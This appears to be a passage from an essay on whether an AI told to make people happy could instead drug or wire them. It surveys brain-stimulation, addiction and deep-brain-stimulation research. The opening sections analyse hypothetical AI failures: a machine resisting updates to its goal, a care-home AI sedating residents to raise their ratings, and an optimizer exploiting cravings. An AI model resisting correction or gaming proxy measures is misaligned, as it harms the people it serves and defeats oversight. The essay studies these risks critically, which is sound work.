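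People are in a similar position with respect to evolution. Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but people who know this still use contraception and don't think they have made a reasoning error.

The same distinction weakens the argument from history. A machine that disregards objections to its goal could still learn from evidence about physics or medicine, so it could become very capable while pursuing the wrong goal. It could also have behaved well throughout its development, because a weak machine may be able to make people smile only by pleasing them.

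Greater intelligence doesn't automatically correct a faulty goal. By 2014, Hibbard had recognized that a machine might act to prevent updates to its goal, because it would judge them by the goal it already had. His book describes a man who refuses an addictive drug because he cares about his health, family, friends and work, which he would neglect as an addict. He too judges a change by his present values. This protects him because those values are good, but the same reasoning would protect a bad goal. Engineers therefore have to give a machine the motive to follow their intentions before it is capable enough to resist correction.

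Loosemore's proposal to make the machine ask first holds up better than the argument from contradiction. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another essay by Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcomes score highest. The device has a regret button, and an outcome takes a huge penalty if the user presses it. When a wish goes wrong, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. This check fails because it is only part of the score. A rule that forbids any action until the programmers approve it works differently, and a machine that truly obeyed it could not rewire them to get their approval. But engineers would still have to make the machine obey the rule and define a fair way of asking, since a misleading question can also produce a "yes".

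The argument about architecture is harder to assess. Spreading values through a network should make a machine less sensitive to one badly worded goal. However, Loosemore's only working examples of such a system are humans, who become addicted to drugs and force harmful plans on people who object. A network without a written goal can also have a single point of failure if one score determines which behaviour its training strengthens.

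### Three different failures

The dispute combines three failures that need different remedies. Suppose the managers of a care home tell an AI to keep the residents happy.

The AI might misread the instruction, for example by taking "happy" to mean "smiling" and stimulating the residents' facial muscles. Hibbard's and Loosemore's objections are strongest here, because a more intelligent system should make fewer such mistakes. If it was trying to do what the managers meant, it would also have a reason to accept their correction.

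Alternatively, the AI might optimize a proxy it learned in training. Suppose its developers trained it on the residents' daily ratings. It may correctly predict that the managers want the residents to have good lives, but its training has strengthened whatever behavior raises the ratings, such as giving a sedative just before the survey. A more intelligent AI could make this worse by finding more ways to raise the ratings.

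Hibbard's 2014 book offers a partial remedy by defining a machine's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its sensor readings. In one example, a machine scores a point whenever its action matches a hidden variable. It can estimate the variable correctly 99% of the time from real observations, but only 50% of the time if it replaces them with invented ones, so it has a reason to leave its sensors alone. A machine with the goal "John Smith is happy" would similarly gain nothing by faking a reading of his happiness. But it would still have a reason to implant an electrode that really made him happy.

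Finally, the AI might correctly optimize a goal that people regret setting. Suppose the managers want the residents to feel as good as possible and approve a drug for this purpose. A month later, they find the residents blissful but indifferent to visitors, and wish they had set a different goal. The AI did not misunderstand them, and requiring it to ask first would not have helped, because the managers would have said yes. Whether they were wrong to set the goal or wrong to regret it depends on whether bliss is good for the residents.

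### What language models changed

Language models usually understand what people mean by an instruction to make someone happy and can explain why a dopamine drip would not satisfy it. Yudkowsky assumed that the machine would encounter strange cases, such as molecular smiley faces, only after training. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, which can include such cases and people's reactions to them. Hibbard's prediction that machines would learn the human consensus about categories has held up well, and misreading the instruction is now the least plausible of the three failures.

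Chatbots also usually act on the intended meaning, which is evidence against the assumption that machines are literal by default. This doesn't refute the reply to Loosemore, however, because developers train chatbots to follow people's intentions. In everyday use, doing what the user meant also tends to earn a high rating, so good behaviour there doesn't show what a model would do when a different answer would earn a higher one. Researchers have tested this by training models on people's reactions.

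Developers can also use a language model to judge outcomes, instead of Hibbard's classifier of faces and voices. The model would easily reject a galaxy of smiley faces, but an optimizer could still search for bad outcomes that the model mistakenly approves. Better understanding doesn't prevent people from giving the system a goal they would regret. If people sincerely ask for permanent bliss, a system that understands them perfectly and does what they mean will try to provide it.

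## Laboratory experiments on pleasure, wanting and drug tolerance

In the formal argument's worked example, the outcome depended on how fast the effect of altering a person fades. Animal experiments have measured something close to this rate since the 1950s. However, they directly measured how hard an animal will work, and researchers took several more decades to show that this can differ from how much pleasure the animal gets.

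### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In late 1953 James Olds, a psychologist who had just arrived at McGill University in Montreal, implanted an electrode in a rat's brain. He was aiming for a part of the midbrain involved in sleep, but he had little surgical experience and the electrode ended up well forward of its target (Norgren, 2015, *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*). When Olds pressed a button to deliver a brief current, the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the current.

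*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's description of the tests that followed. The experimenters could steer the rat to almost any spot in a box by rewarding each step in the right direction with a small shock to the brain. They then kept it from food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food in both arms. It received the shock halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to that point and stopped there every time instead of going on to the food.

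Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for thirty minutes, so the experimenters could check that the rats were pressing for the current. The first rat Olds tested with a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

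Much higher rates followed once Olds tried other parts of the brain. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gives these figures:

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
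| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| No current (after the first hour) | 5 or fewer |

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and sexual behaviour. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan report from the 1960s, gives the rate for the outer part of the hypothalamus as 10,000 an hour.

These numbers are limited evidence because each press delivered at most half a second of current, so a rat had to press constantly for a steady supply. Olds also thought the pressing rate depended on how many reward cells happened to surround the electrode's tip.

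Two other tests better show how strong the effect is. In one, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at another. Well-fed rats endured much more painful foot shocks to get the current than rats deprived of food for 24 hours endured to get a meal. Olds estimated that in some cases the drive for the current was at least twice as strong as the hunger. The other test used a maze, partly to answer critics who thought the current merely forced the animal into repetitive movements. On their first run each day, before receiving any current that day, the rats took over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. They had evidently learned where the current was and were running to get it.

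Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how access to brain stimulation affected food-deprived rats' pressing for food. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes would starve for stimulation when tested in short daily sessions, in which time spent pressing for stimulation left less time to press for food. Writers often cite the experiment as proof that rats will starve for brain stimulation, but it doesn't show that a rat with constant access to food would do so, or that an electrode in the septal area, further forward in the brain, would have the same effect.

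### Satiety and tolerance

A rat that has eaten enough stops working for food. To find out whether rats also become sated with electrical brain stimulation, Olds let them press a lever for it around the clock for two days. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus generally continued for as long as they were physically able. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area that pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for one hour a day pressed only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the lever all day.

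Experiments with newer methods support the hypothalamic result. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, genetically altered mice so that laser light would activate their dopamine neurons, and let them press a lever for the light. The mice's pressing did not decline with satiation, as pressing for food does. But when the experimenters changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their pace to match. Rossi and colleagues took this as a sign that the mice were regulating how often they received the stimulation rather than seeking as much as possible. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015), in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, list brain stimulation, money and some drugs among the very few rewards that might have no phase of satiety.

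Unlike satiety, which occurs within a single session, tolerance builds up over repeated ones. Rats that had the lever for an hour a day kept pressing at the same rate for as many months as Olds tested them. One rat with an electrode in the septal region took the same test every day for eight months at a range of currents. Throughout, it started pressing at the same weak current and its pressing levelled off at the same rate, so it didn't need a stronger current to keep working. Yampolskiy claims, without giving measurements of this kind, that direct stimulation causes no tolerance, and these results support him as far as rats' willingness to work is concerned. If presses measured pleasure, this would correspond to alteration without fading in the worked example.

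Individual animals respond differently to punishment even under identical conditions. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, researchers trained mice to stimulate their own dopamine neurons with light, then added a foot shock to every third stimulation. Some mice continued despite the shocks, while others soon cut back. The two groups had differed in how they worked for the light during training, so an animal's history of self-stimulation may affect how it responds to punishment.

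### Whether pressing means pleasure

Norgren, who studied under Olds, explains that psychologists in the 1950s treated reinforcement as a synonym for reward and took reward to mean pleasure. They had some independent reason to think that the current felt good. In 1936, Erna and Frederic Gibbs had stimulated more than 400 sites in the brains of awake cats, and only three made the cats purr. All three were in the part of the hypothalamus where Olds later found the highest press rates in rats.

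Other findings are harder to explain as pleasure. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that started eating when its hypothalamus received current also stimulated itself at a high rate. If the current felt like the satisfaction of a good meal, it should have made the rats less interested in food. Olds had noticed this too and suggested that one electrode might be activating neighbouring systems for drive and reward. Thompson describes a 1971 experiment that partly supports this explanation. With much finer electrodes, Olds and two colleagues found places where rats would stimulate themselves but the current triggered no eating or drinking. Even there, the rats' behaviour showed only that they would work for the current, not that they enjoyed it.

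### Separating liking from wanting

To separate the two, researchers needed a sign of pleasure that didn't depend on effort. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. Kent Berridge and colleagues used these reactions to test the dominant theory of the 1980s, that dopamine produces pleasure. If it did, rats without dopamine should have stopped licking their lips at sugar.

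Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they reacted normally when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. Their facial reactions could still change, so they were not a fixed reflex. The rats gaped at the taste after experimenters taught them to associate it with illness, and a drug that acts on other brain chemicals made them react more favourably to another sweet taste. In the reverse experiment, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without making them like it more.

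Opioids, which include morphine and similar substances that the brain makes itself, seem to be more closely involved in pleasure. Researchers have found small "hedonic hotspots" in rats' brains, each roughly a cubic millimetre, where injecting an opioid drug increases the rats' favourable reactions to sweetness. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger tested the connection in people using naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors (*Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, 2018). Twenty-one young men had to press a button quickly to win money or see an erotic picture, once on naloxone and once on a placebo. Naloxone lowered the men's pleasure ratings, most clearly for the most explicit pictures. It also reduced activity in several reward-related brain areas when a picture appeared, but not while the men were waiting for one.

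This is good evidence that opioids contribute to human pleasure, though it separates pleasure from wanting less clearly than the rat experiments do. On naloxone, the men were also less frustrated when they missed a picture, which could mean they had wanted it less. An earlier study in which volunteers only looked at pictures found no effect of naloxone on pleasure. Blocking normal pleasure with a drug also does not show that a drug could produce abnormal pleasure that lasts.

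Human evidence on dopamine comes largely from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which patients rated sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people did, even when they were apathetic about them. Many patients take L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine. Some come to crave it, take far more than their doctors prescribe and visit several neurologists to get it, although they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. In one brain-imaging study of such patients, those who released more dopamine in response to L-DOPA reported a stronger compulsive wanting for the drug, but dopamine release was not related to how much they liked it.

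The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux objects to inferring feelings from animal behaviour because, in his view, science cannot determine whether an animal that reacts emotionally also feels anything. Berridge replies in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that nobody can be certain about another person's feelings either, and that people's descriptions of their own feelings can be wrong. Paying attention to a pleasure in order to describe it may also weaken it. Rats' facial reactions and patients' ratings are therefore both seriously flawed as evidence, but in different ways, so the conclusion about dopamine that both support is considerably stronger than it would be with only one of them.

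An animal can even want something it has no reason to like. Rats normally avoid an electrified rod after touching it once or twice. But when experimenters stimulated the amygdala, a region that can activate the dopamine system, during encounters with the rod, the rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge call this "wanting what hurts".

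### Tolerance, withdrawal and a shifted baseline

Drugs also act on the brain directly, and people develop tolerance to many of them, needing larger doses over time to get the same effect. For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and, as tolerance develops, keep taking it to avoid withdrawal, the unpleasant state that follows when they stop.

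In 1974, Richard Solomon and John Corbit generalized this idea as *opponent-process theory*. A drug first triggers a pleasant response, called the a-process. The brain then produces an unpleasant response, the b-process, which pulls mood back towards normal. With repeated use, the a-process stays the same, but the b-process becomes stronger and lasts longer. The person therefore gets less pleasure while the drug is active and feels worse once it has worn off.

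In an invented example, ordinary mood is 0, a dose adds 10 points, and the b-process subtracts 2. The first dose raises mood to 8, and mood then falls to a mild low of −2. After weeks of use, the b-process subtracts 7, so the same dose raises mood only to 3 and is followed by a low of −7. Getting back to 8 would require a dose that adds 15 points, and a larger dose may strengthen the b-process further.

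George Koob and Michel Le Moal added that the brain may not recover fully between doses, which would lower the person's baseline mood. If mood is still 4 points below its original level when the person takes the next dose, the same dose raises it only to −1, so they feel worse on the drug than they did before they first tried it.

The main evidence for a shifted baseline comes from rats that can both take cocaine and stimulate their own brains. Researchers measure the *reward threshold*, the weakest current that a rat will work for. Drugs of abuse lower it at first, and a raised threshold suggests that the reward system has become less sensitive. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes an experiment in which one group of rats had access to cocaine for one hour per session and another for six hours. The one-hour group's intake and thresholds stayed level. In the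 six-hour group, thresholds rose from session to session and did not return to normal before the next session began. This rise came before the increase in cocaine use and was closely correlated with it. *The dark side of emotion* reports similar results for methamphetamine, heroin and nicotine, and *Decreases in Brain Reward Function Reflect Nicotine- and Methamphetamine-Withdrawal Aversion in Rats* adds that thresholds also rise during withdrawal from alcohol and opiates.

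The pattern of use seems to matter as much as the drug. Morphine makes rats more willing to stimulate their brains, and according to *Heroin and its metabolites*, rats developed no tolerance to this effect after several weeks of intermittent treatment, even at increasing doses. But a threshold measures what a rat will work for. Researchers often interpret a lower threshold as euphoria and a higher one as its opposite, which repeats the assumption people made about Olds's rats.

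### The dispute over drug pleasure

If the baseline shifts as Koob and Le Moal propose, people with an addiction should enjoy their drug less over time. Robinson and Berridge's 2024 review finds little objective evidence that they usually do. The review is not a neutral source, because it defends the pair's own theory, incentive sensitization, but on this point Robinson and Berridge accept a critic's evidence. A diagram in their original 1993 article showed liking declining moderately, and they now say they drew it this way to accommodate researchers who believed that tolerance reduces pleasure.

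Their best human evidence is a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". Another study observed people for 28 days after they stopped taking high doses of cocaine. Their symptoms were modest and fairly brief, and their mood was not lastingly disrupted. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the baseline stays low for long.

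However, people with addictions often increase their doses, and clinicians widely accept that the euphoria fades. Nora Volkow and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people with an addiction no longer feel the euphoria they felt when they first used the drug, and linked this to a weaker release of dopamine. Some brain scans also show that people with addictions have fewer D2 dopamine receptors.

Robinson and Berridge answer each point. People might take larger doses because they have become tolerant to the unpleasant or disabling effects that used to limit their doses. The loss of receptors could result from heavy drug use, and some studies don't find any loss. More fundamentally, a weaker dopamine response is evidence of weaker pleasure only if dopamine produces pleasure.

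The two sides also disagree about whether the dopamine system becomes too weak or too reactive. They may disagree partly because of where researchers test people. A laboratory contains few reminders of drug use, and Robinson and Berridge argue that sensitization often appears only in settings that a person associates with the drug. For example, cocaine users showed a sensitized dopamine response when they prepared the drug with their own equipment, but not without that equipment. Timing also matters, because tolerance can hide sensitization for days or weeks in rats with six-hour access to cocaine. Researchers found sensitization when they tested the rats after 30 days without the drug.

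The evidence for growing wanting is therefore stronger than the evidence for fading pleasure, but this doesn't make lasting bliss likely. The drinkers who still liked alcohol after ten years drank only from time to time, and nobody in these studies felt continuous pleasure. Withdrawal also occurs, even if it isn't the main cause of addiction. An optimizer that spaced out doses to avoid tolerance would risk strengthening addiction instead, because in rats, intermittent bingeing on cocaine produces the strongest sensitization and the most addiction-like behaviour.

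Not everyone responds this way. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, so an average over many people could hide very different outcomes.

### Targets based on choices, requests or dopamine

In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more, although they felt no effect from either substance, said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were pressing them equally. An optimizer that inferred what makes people happy from their choices would have counted the cocaine as making their lives better.

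Willingness to pay has the same weakness. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a study in which thirsty volunteers were shown happy, angry or neutral faces too briefly to notice them. Those shown happy faces poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered more money for it than those shown neutral faces, although their ratings of their own mood hadn't changed. A seller that optimized for revenue could learn to use cues like these without making the drink more enjoyable.

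Granting people's conscious requests is not necessarily safer, because a sincere request can come from a craving. The patients who went from one neurologist to another for more L-DOPA were sincere, and a system that granted all their requests would have fed their craving.

An optimizer that measured dopamine directly would do no better. Dopamine neurons often respond more strongly to a cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself. Rats are also more attracted to a cue that is followed by food half the time than to one that is always followed by food. A system could therefore keep dopamine high with frequent cues and unpredictable rewards, much as a slot machine does, without making the person enjoy life more.

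Ratings of pleasure at the moment of reward are a better guide to liking than any of these. But Buchel and colleagues' volunteers rated money higher than erotic pictures, even though their skin showed a stronger sweat response to the pictures. The researchers suspected that some of the men were too embarrassed to rate the pictures honestly.

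## Case reports of people who stimulated their own brains

Unlike Olds's rats, people with electrodes in their brains can describe what the current feels like. Most of the early descriptions come from the psychiatrist Robert Heath's programme at Tulane University in New Orleans. Writers often cite his patients, along with a woman whose doctors published her case in 1986, as proof that an electrode can produce bliss in humans.

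### Heath's programme at Tulane

According to Baumeister (2000), *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, the work began in 1950 and involved about 100 patients over three decades. The first had schizophrenia, and Heath later treated people with depression, epilepsy and chronic pain. Most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, according to two journalists quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. Heath and his co-workers drilled through the skull and placed electrodes at chosen sites, where they left them for a few days at first and later for years. AANS Neurosurgeon's *In Review* notes that he began several years before the first psychiatric drugs appeared. The alternatives at the time included lobotomy.

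Heath thought schizophrenia was a disease of the brain, though many psychiatrists then blamed it on childhood trauma. *The man who fried gay people's brains* (Colvile, 2016) describes how Heath at first expected the current to wake the brain from a sleep-like state, and later expected it to make up for defective pleasure centres. His favourite target was what he called the "septal region", deep in the front half of the brain. It covered much more than the septum, including the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and part of the hypothalamus, so we can't tell from the label which structure the current was affecting.

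In 1956 Heath announced that he had found the cause of schizophrenia, a substance in patients' blood that he called taraxein. He reported that injecting it produced symptoms of schizophrenia for a couple of hours. No other laboratory could find the substance. His colleague James Eaton, who watched a failed demonstration, concluded that the patients acted mad because they realized Heath wanted them to. When other doctors gave the injection, the patients' behaviour didn't change. This matters for the electrode studies because they also relied on what Heath's patients did and said in front of him.

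Heath told journalists that septal stimulation stopped violent patients' rages and relieved the pain of cancer. But according to HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain*, a few pulses of current rarely cured anyone, so Heath had to develop safer electrodes that could stay in the brain for years and allow repeated treatment. Critics accuse him of seriously harming many patients, while former colleagues remember him as a devoted doctor. Heath said he operated only on incurable people for whom everything else had failed. Colvile doubts this was always true, and quotes Baumeister's view that the experiments were "dubious and precarious" even by the standards of their time.

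### A lever and a button

*Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man* (Bishop, Elder and Heath, 1963) reports an experiment that applied Olds's method to a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes the experiment. The man had electrodes in eight brain structures, including the septal area, the amygdala and the caudate nucleus, and the researchers labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive". He had a lever and a button that each sent current through one electrode. During the experiment, the researchers changed which electrode each control operated and varied the current.

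Switching the sites helps to rule out the possibility that a man presses the lever only because he is bored or because a doctor has put it in front of him. If so, he should press in much the same way when the lever is connected to a different part of his brain. Koivuniemi and Otto conclude that the stimulation clearly influenced what the man did, as the researchers had good reason to expect from work on rats, cats, dogs, goats, monkeys and dolphins. This is evidence that current can steer human behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about pleasure.

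The paper calls the man "clearly nonnormal" and does not state that he consented or understood the purpose. Koivuniemi and Otto use the experiment as their clear example of mind control, which they define as deliberately using brain stimulation to change someone's behaviour without their consent.

Heath also asked patients why they stimulated themselves. He reported on two patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) and concluded that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. He reached this conclusion nine years before his most famous case, and popular accounts of his work usually leave it out.

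One of his patients had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. For 17 weeks, the patient carried a small stimulator that counted his presses at several sites. According to the physiologist José Delgado's account in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, he used a septal button the most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. He therefore had at least three possible reasons to press it, which the counter could not distinguish: he enjoyed the feeling, he was trying to reach an orgasm, and he wanted to stay awake.

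### Patient B-19

*Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes a 24-year-old man with temporal lobe epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for chronic suicidal depression. Heath called him patient B-19. For limited periods, B-19 could use a push-button device to stimulate several regions of his own brain. In one three-hour period he stimulated the septal region 1,200 times, or about once every nine seconds. On two other occasions he did so 1,500 and 900 times. Many of Olds's rats stimulated themselves at a far higher rate, but B-19 protested every time the staff took the device away.

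Heath, quoted in Scientific American, said that B-19 reported feeling "pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)" as well as sexual arousal. Moan and Heath add euphoria, relaxation and confidence. If these descriptions are accurate, they are better evidence of pleasure than any number of presses. But they are a summary by Heath, who designed the experiment and hoped it would succeed.

Heath wanted to make B-19 heterosexual. American psychiatrists still officially classed homosexuality as a sexual deviation, and B-19 reportedly found the idea of sex with women repugnant. Heath reported that during the period of stimulation, B-19 took more interest in the women on the ward staff and became aroused by a heterosexual pornographic film. Heath then paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with B-19 in a curtained room at the laboratory while the researchers recorded B-19's brain waves and stimulated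 his septal region.

B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. A reporter at the time suggested that he had accepted the "cure" in return for leniency. John Goethe, who worked with Heath, says B-19 came to Heath for help with his sexuality. Even if Goethe is right, a suicidal man in custody was in a poor position to refuse, and he had reason to tell Heath what Heath hoped to hear.

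Heath claimed success, writing that B-19 went on to have a ten-month relationship with a married woman and had sex with men only twice more, for money. Goethe, who knew B-19, remembers someone who had little interest in sex of any kind, drifted between jobs and "was not a happy camper about a lot of things". This recollection is informal evidence, but nothing in it suggests that a few sessions of intense stimulation left B-19 lastingly happier.

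### The woman with a thalamic electrode

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a case unrelated to Heath's work. Doctors treated a 48-year-old woman's chronic pain by implanting an electrode in her right thalamus, a part of the brain that relays sensations, and gave her control of the stimulator. Soon afterwards she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations.

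Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case history. The woman got the most pleasure from continuous stimulation at 75% of the maximum strength, often with short bursts at full strength. She became strongly aroused, but the bursts never brought her to orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and she developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She continued despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, and often tampered with the device, trying to make the current stronger.

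At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the two years before the report, her compulsive use came with frequent attacks of anxiety, a sense of being detached from herself, bouts of excessive drinking of fluids and almost complete inactivity. Her family eventually pressed her to seek help, according to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*

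When her doctors tested her with the current on, her pupils widened, her left side became weak and lost sensation, and her levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose. Her verbal abilities got worse, while her handling of visual and spatial information improved. Brain scans showed that both hemispheres were using more glucose. The current evidently affected much more than a small pleasure centre. None of these measurements can establish how much she enjoyed it, since cortisol and pupil size also increase with fear or effort.

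Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. The woman's behaviour supports this better than any of Heath's cases do. She kept stimulating herself for years outside any experiment, despite serious harm to herself and against her family's wishes, so it is implausible that she did it to please a researcher.

Her case also complicates the question of whose judgement an optimizer should use. In the formal example, Bob objects before he is changed and approves afterwards. This woman kept changing her mind afterwards, wanting the stimulator taken away and then wanting it back. A system that granted her most recent request would have returned it every time she asked.

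### Were they in bliss?

Stories about Heath's patients often go well beyond these reports. Harry Bailey, an Australian doctor who worked briefly with Heath, described people walking around pressing their buttons and having "continuous orgasms". Colvile traces the remark to a rambling, drunken speech that Bailey gave decades later. The man with narcolepsy and the woman with the thalamic electrode both reported instead that their arousal kept building without reaching orgasm.

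Kent Berridge, whose experiments on rats helped to separate liking from wanting, and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach have argued that most so-called pleasure electrodes mainly produced wanting rather than pleasure. People wanted the next press, and sometimes whatever or whoever was nearby. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that a person may mistake this state for pleasure because it can be exciting when everything seems attractive. Berridge had found something similar in rats in 1991. Stimulating the hypothalamus made them overeat, but during the stimulation their faces showed, if anything, more disgust at sugar. Even Olds, in his last publication, left open whether the brain sites that animals will work to stimulate have anything like pleasure in common.

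Much in the human cases fits this argument. The man with narcolepsy was impatient and anxious while using the button he pressed most. B-19 grew more interested in the women around him, and it seems that other people had become more attractive to him. The woman asked for protection from the device, which is common among people who crave something but unusual among people who are just enjoying themselves.

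But the patients' own words are evidence against this argument. B-19 reportedly felt relaxed as well as euphoric, and relaxation would be odd if the current produced only craving. The case history of the woman describes her response as pleasurable. Berridge and his colleagues rely on people's ratings elsewhere, for example those of patients with Parkinson's disease, so they need a specific reason to reject B-19's report. One reason might be that Heath asked the questions, but this would count against everything his patients told him, including the statements that support Berridge and Kringelbach's argument.

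The anatomy is also inconclusive. In rats, the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum each contain a hedonic hotspot, and Heath's septal region included both structures. An electrode there could have activated a hotspot or affected only the surrounding tissue.

Another patient seemed to feel good from stimulation without having a button to press. Delgado and two colleagues stimulated the caudate nucleus of a man with epilepsy who was usually reserved and worried about his illness. In the account that Koivuniemi and Otto quote, he began to talk more than twice as much within 30 seconds, became friendly and euphoric, and ended up joking and singing loudly. This happened in three sessions, but not when the researchers stimulated other areas. He wasn't working for the current, so it is hard to describe his mood as a craving for more. The euphoria lasted only about ten minutes, and then he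 gradually returned to normal.

Some of the pleasure may have been relief. Heath admitted that septal stimulation affected people differently, mostly amplifying emotions rather than creating them, and did much less for people who were already contented. A severely depressed man who briefly feels normal may well call the experience wonderful and object when it stops. If relief was the main effect, the same electrode might do little for a healthy person, and a machine that used it to try to raise everyone's happiness would fall short.

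### How far the cases can be trusted

The psychologist Elliot Valenstein, who criticized the Tulane work in his 1973 book *Brain Control*, thought Heath's experiments lacked controls and that Heath read what he wanted into his data. People Valenstein spoke to said many patients pressed their buttons because they believed Heath wanted them to, and that the experience wasn't really pleasurable. This is second-hand, but the taraxein demonstration makes it believable. Heath could have tested it by secretly disconnecting the button, as Olds did with his rats' lever, and by having someone who didn't know whether the current was on ask the patients how they felt. The accounts of B-19's sessions mention no such check. Switching electrodes in the 1963 experiment came closer, but it tested only the man's behavior.

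The reports also can't be used to work out how often electrodes lead to compulsive use, because the cases are not a representative sample. About 100 people went through the Tulane programme, and the ones who became famous had the most striking stories. Doctors wrote up the woman with the thalamic electrode because her behaviour was unusual. All of the patients were seriously ill or in pain, and several had conditions that affect mood or judgement.

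Even so, the woman's case alone shows that direct stimulation can take over a person's life. The formal argument also requires a lasting rise in the person's own score. B-19 had his device for a few hours at a time, and the singing patient's good mood lasted minutes. The woman had her device for years and may have enjoyed it often, but nobody recorded how her pleasure changed. Her attempts to strengthen the current could mean that she had developed tolerance, or that she craved more of something that felt as good as ever. By the end, she was anxious and inactive, which is poor evidence of a lasting rise in her score.

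## Mood and euphoria in clinical deep brain stimulation

The cases of Heath's patients and the woman with the thalamic electrode provide little evidence of how their feelings changed with the strength of the current. Modern deep brain stimulation (DBS) provides more, because clinicians adjust the current in small steps and often ask the patient how each step feels.

A surgeon places a thin lead in the brain, usually one on each side, and runs a wire under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator near the collarbone. Each lead has several metal contacts a few millimetres apart, so a clinician can shift the stimulation slightly without another operation. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson’s Disease* describes the main settings:

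- *Amplitude* is the strength of the pulses, in volts or milliamps.
- *Pulse width* is how long each pulse lasts, often 60 millionths of a second.
- *Frequency* is the number of pulses per second, often about 130.
- *Mode* determines how far the current spreads. In monopolar mode it flows between a contact and the generator's case and affects a roughly spherical region. In bipolar mode it flows between two contacts on the same lead and spreads less.

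The energy delivered each second is V² × pulse width × frequency ÷ R, where V is the voltage and R is the electrical resistance. Raising the voltage from 3 to 4 volts therefore increases the energy by 78% if nothing else changes. But the location of the current can matter more than the amount of energy. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson’s Disease* describes a 66-year-old man who became so agitated under stimulation that he crushed his glasses and cut his face. His doctors switched to a higher contact on one lead and increased the total energy, and two days later he reported that his anger had gone. The new contact had probably moved the current away from circuits involved in emotion.

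### One patient at five voltages

The clearest example of mood changing with dose is a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and went to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. There the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10. Synofzik and two colleagues published the case in 2012, and Nautilus gives these results:

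| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 (chosen setting) | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt an ecstasy that was almost out of control, and his anxiety returned. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which also drained the $5,000 battery more slowly.

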